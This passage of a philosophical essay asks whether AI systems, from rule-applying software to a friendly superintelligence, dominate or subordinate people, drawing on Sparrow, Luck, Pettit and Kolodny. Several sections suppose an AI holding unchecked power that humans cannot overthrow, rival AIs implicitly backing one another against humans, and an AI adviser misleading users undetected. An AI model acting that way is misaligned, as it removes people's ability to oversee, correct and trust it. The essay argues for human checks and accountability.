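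Sparrow considers several ways a machine might avoid having arbitrary power. It might interfere only for our own good, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might consult us first and do what we decide. Sparrow replies that citizens whose government consults them are free only if they can also overthrow it, and a superintelligence could prevent that. Finally, engineers might build a machine that could never want to act against us. Sparrow doubts they could do this with a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent.

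He also uses Pettit's eyeball test. Free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People living under a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs have reason to please whoever feeds them.

The argument is persuasive about what we would lose, but its steps don't fully support its conclusion. We can want freedom and other things too, such as an end to most diseases, and the first step doesn't rule out giving up some freedom to get them. Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which we should accept life as pets, though he thinks we should see that prospect as a threat and not a promise.

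### Luck's reply about God

Luck replies by applying Sparrow's argument to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know what was best and nothing irrational could stop it from acting on that knowledge. Yet humans couldn't control or overthrow God, or look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's argument works, we should hope that God doesn't exist. This holds even for a God who has never interfered, because having the power to interfere is enough for the argument to apply.

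Some people will accept that conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God. A believer could also reply that Swinburne's God couldn't want to do wrong, while a machine is friendly only because its training happened to turn out well, and further training could change it. Luck is still right that anyone who would welcome a good God can't object to unchecked power as such.

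Luck's own solution is to deny that we should want to be completely free. He imagines that a superintelligence makes humanity so rich and decadent that people decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In one version the machine can't act against our interests, so the attack goes ahead, while in the other it can, and it stops us. The second future is better, although the machine in it dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want only "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while something is still able to stop us when it should.

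Luck compares this with parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because removing all of the parents' unchecked power would also destroy the intimacy and care that children need. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

The story of the aliens shows that we should want something to be able to stop us from killing them, but not that it should be unaccountable. On Pettit's view, laws against murder restrain people without dominating them, as long as citizens control the laws. A court in which both humans and aliens had a say could restrain humanity in the same way. There may be emergencies that only an unchecked machine could handle, but Luck would have to argue for that separately. Parents' power also has limits that a superintelligence's might not, because children grow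 up and a court can take them away from cruel parents.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, answer that Luck's approach is highly problematic if we understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. The second claim is easier to defend. If we don't understand the machine, we can't tell whether it is the sort of agent that ought to dominate us, or will remain one. If we do understand it, the people who designed it probably decided how much freedom was optimal, and the rest of us would then be living under their judgment. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

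People could reasonably regret losing their freedom to a benevolent machine without resenting it, just as someone can regret a necessary amputation without resenting the surgeon. If Sparrow is right, resentment is justified, but it should be directed first at the people who built the machine knowing what power it would have. The machine didn't choose to be everyone's master, though it might also deserve some resentment if it could give up its power and refused.

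### Being set beneath another person

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks that what is wrong with having a master is being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that republicans have misunderstood this. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he says this inferiority can take any of three forms. The other person may have more power over you than you have over him, he may be better able to get people to obey him, or society may show him more respect and courtesy. The relation must be ongoing and between natural persons, so Kolodny thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether you rank above or below Indonesia or Procter & Gamble.

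Kolodny is discussing states, churches and companies there, but a diagnostic system isn't a natural person either. So on his view our doctor can't be inferior to it, however much better it is at diagnosis and however many orders it gives her. But she can be inferior to the people who control it. Kolodny notes that when a family collectively owns a slave, the slave may be inferior to each member. Likewise, if a few executives jointly decide what the software will require of her, she may be inferior to each of them.

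He also points out that people without a boss have many of the same complaints as people with one. A self-employed hairdresser's clients watch her work all day. Self-employed workers may have to put up with unsafe conditions because their competitors do. Replacing a manager with software won't remove these complaints, because they are about the work.

Other complaints do require a boss. Suppose a boss could fairly fire an employee or keep him, and tells him, "Unless you wash my car, you're fired." The boss wrongs him, even though the employee wasn't entitled to the job and the threat gives him a new way to keep it. Another boss wrongs an employee by promoting his own nephew instead of her, though she would do the job far better. Kolodny explains such wrongs as abuses of a superior position. Software has no personal errands or relatives, so a well-designed program could remove these complaints,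 which come from inferiority, unless its owner can tell it to favour his nephew.

Kolodny's restriction to natural persons is easier to accept for Indonesia than for a machine. Unlike Indonesia, the system gives the doctor instructions in plain language, and patients may come to trust and admire it more than they do her. If such a machine also had feelings and interests like a person's, there would be little reason to call the ranking a category mistake. His view is therefore most reassuring about machines that are clearly not persons.

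### Pettit against Kolodny

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares the two ideals. He says someone dominates you if they can interfere more or less at will in the choices that matter for a good life in your society, such as where you live and whom you associate with. They can do this by removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving you about it or threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire you for your political opinions dominates you even if they always let you speak.

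A dominator must be an agent that knows about its power, but it doesn't have to be a natural person. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He applies this definition to groups such as councils and teams of lifeguards, not to AI. But some AI systems already seem to meet it, such as the models that planned series of experiments for Jaffe and Sherburn. Such a system could dominate people if it had a real power to interfere in their lives and represented itself as having that power. A simple scheduling program can't dominate the nurses whose shifts it assigns, because it doesn't represent itself at all, but the managers who can change its rules can dominate them.

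Applied to the doctor's situation, and assuming that something as important as her livelihood is at stake, the two views give these answers:

| Situation | Does anyone dominate her? | Does anyone subordinate her? |
|---|---|---|
| She may ignore an accurate system | No | No |
| She must follow software that managers can change at will | Yes, the managers | Yes, the managers |
| The managers regret having this power and never use it | Yes, the managers | No, on Pettit's reading of Kolodny |
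| A friendly superintelligence knows that nobody can stop it | Yes, the machine | No |
| Simple software applies rules that citizens control and can challenge | No | No |

Pettit cares most about the third row. On his reading of Kolodny, a difference in power becomes subordination only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one submits to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says that if Torvald had only goodwill toward her and regretted that power, he would no longer subordinate her, but he would still dominate her until the law changed. Pettit also draws the awkward conclusion that the weaker party can end her subordination by becoming defiant or indifferent, and so may be partly to blame if she doesn't.

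Pettit's view better explains why someone with a kind master should still want to be free of him, while Kolodny's better explains why people mind some kinds of power more than others. For example, a doctor may feel helpless if a program has unchecked control over their rota, but if a former classmate has that control, the doctor has also lost social standing.

Neither view implies that a doctor should resent a machine. Pettit distinguishes having a complaint from having someone to blame. In his example, a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills worthless. Even if nobody intended this, they can complain to the state when it could help them but doesn't. He warns against turning every complaint into an accusation, because the point of politics is to rebuild institutions more than to punish wrongdoers. A doctor under an unchecked machine can therefore have a serious complaint even if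 nobody has shown her ill will. She has reason for resentment if the people who could fix the problem hear her complaint and ignore it.

### When software replaces officials

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that people who object to domination or hierarchy have good reason to want machines to apply the law. Its example is a police officer who may search anyone he has a "reasonable suspicion" about. Even if voters approved this rule and the officer is a decent man, whether he searches you depends on his judgment. A camera that tickets drivers for running red lights isn't affected by mood or by how polite the driver is. On the republican view, the camera can't dominate anyone because it has no will of its own, and on Kolodny's view, it can't be anyone's social superior.

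Sparks and Jayaram argue that even if such systems only transmit their designers' will, they would be an improvement. Someone who sets a rule in advance can't vary it from case to case, so people know where they stand and don't have to seek anyone's favour. But they agree that this is not enough. The public's representatives should adopt the system, its decisions should depend only on factors everyone can accept, and people should be able to challenge them. A bank's program for approving loans doesn't meet these conditions, because it encodes the interests of bankers whom customers didn't choose and can't overrule. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten freedom from unaccountable power.

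The doctor's hospital is more like the bank than a democratic government. Her software may protect her from a spiteful head of department, but if the administrators alone chose it and can change it at will, it also increases their power. An impartial program can also enforce an unjust rule. If the law assigned people to castes, a machine that applied it consistently would still treat the lower castes as inferior.

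Sparks and Jayaram also try to explain why most people would be uneasy if a machine sentenced them to prison, even justly. They suggest that when a human judge evaluates you, you can evaluate her too, and she can feel your blame. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes may not reproach the upper castes who judge them. A machine can accept a correction, but nobody can sensibly reproach it. Its designers are far from the decision and can say that they didn't foresee it.

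On Strawson's account, the doctor has no reason to resent a program, so she can stop being angry with it. But if being able to hold those who direct us responsible is part of being their equal, she has also lost something by working under a thing she can't blame. I find this only partly convincing. The lower castes couldn't reproach the upper because society considered them unworthy to, while nobody thinks people are unworthy to reproach a traffic camera. And the loss is much smaller if a named person has to answer for each decision. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much the loss matters either. They say society isn't like a marriage, which would be poorer if husbands and wives couldn't reproach each other.

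They set aside advanced AI with something like a will, which they thought was remote in 2022. Such a machine would reverse much of their argument. It could dominate people, who might reasonably resent it.

### Consent, revocation, appeal and rivals

If the doctor had agreed to the arrangement, she would have less reason to resent it, because it is hard to accuse someone of disregarding your wishes when he is doing what you asked. But consent does less to prevent domination. If people voted to give a superintelligence permanent control, it would have as much unchecked power as if it had seized control, and their children wouldn't have voted.

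A machine might also shape what people are willing to accept. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales discusses the Delta caste in the novel *Brave New World*, whose members are conditioned from infancy to be good servants. Bales worries about humans designing AI systems that want to serve them, but the same worry applies in the other direction. If a system chose what people read and whom they met, their contentment with it would be poor evidence that they had freely accepted it.

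The power to take control back is more valuable than consent, because it protects people if their master changes for the worse. But people must be able to use that power, and reliance can make this difficult. A hospital can switch off its diagnostic system at any time, but if its doctors have forgotten how to work without it, doing so would harm patients, and the hospital will hesitate even when the system has gone wrong. If only the hospital's directors hold this power, they may dominate our doctor even though the machine doesn't. She can leave, which gives her some protection, but less if every other hospital buys the same system.

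A doctor might have a right to appeal against software's assessment of her work. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for decisions by the state. If the authorities put a prison next to your house, you should have good reason to think that a fair process would have led to this even if no official had been hostile to you. A doctor who lost her appeal could have the same reassurance, as long as she had a real chance of winning. An explanation from someone who can't change the result wouldn't give her that reassurance.

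Appeals are harder to design when the machine is the better judge. In the earlier example, the system was right in 79% of its disagreements with the doctor. A panel that knew only this would be right most often if it rejected every appeal, so her right to appeal would never help her. Appeals can work if the panel considers facts that the system didn't have, or decides questions on which the system has no special authority, such as whether it is fair to count a month of illness against her.

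Rival machines might check one another. Kolodny has argued that this can't satisfy republicans, since any group of agents might combine against you and leave you at their mercy. Pettit answers that a group might form in the future even if no existing group is able to interfere with you. The possibility that one will form is a risk, and how much you should worry about it depends on how likely it is. You are dominated only if an existing group can interfere with you. But agents don't need a formal agreement to dominate someone as a group. Pettit imagines that you walk into a café full of hostile racists. If each of them knows that the others would back him up if he told you to leave, they already dominate you as a group. Ten AI systems from ten companies would dominate humans in the same way if each could count on the others to support it against them.

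Even real rivalry between AI systems would give people only limited protection. A small country between two empires may keep its independence for a century because neither will let the other take it, but it doesn't control either of them. For fuller protection, people would need to be able to direct at least one of the systems or decide which kept its power.

The people who own the machines would need checks as well. In *Replies*, Kolodny considers complaints about a whole society's material and symbolic frameworks. He suggests either giving people equal influence over the frameworks or changing them so that they don't give some people more power or undeserved regard than others. For AI, the first remedy might mean public control of the most powerful systems, and the second might mean limits on what their owners can use them for.

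### Knowing more without ruling

Sparrow says that we couldn't have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because we wouldn't be its equals. This confuses inequality in knowledge with inequality in the power to decide. A patient can relate to a brilliant surgeon as an equal because, although she knows far more than he does, she can't operate without his permission. Both sides of the dispute over Raz's account of authority agreed that being an expert doesn't give anyone the right to command. In principle, a superintelligence could be in the surgeon's position, knowing more than anyone while people decide what to do with its advice.

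However, advice can also carry power. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so an adviser can dominate people without giving orders if they can't tell when it is misleading them and nobody else can stop it. The surgeon would have this power over her patient if she could invent a tumour and no other doctor could read the scan. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026) responds to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz on this kind of danger. Queloz had criticised a proposal for AI advisers that adapt to each user and reason along with them. According to the paper, his objection is that these features, though appealing, don't protect users well enough against manipulation by bad actors.

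Superior knowledge therefore brings less power when people can check it. A machine that finds proofs mathematicians couldn't find gains no power over them if they can verify each one with a proof checker such as Lean. Our doctor can't check a diagnosis that way, but she can order a biopsy, ask a second system that learned from different data, or wait to see whether the patient recovers. If the hospital allows these checks and acts on what she finds, she can work with a far better diagnostician without it having power over her. If the hospital forbids the checks because they take too long, she has good reason to resent the people who made that rule, even in a year when the system makes no mistakes.
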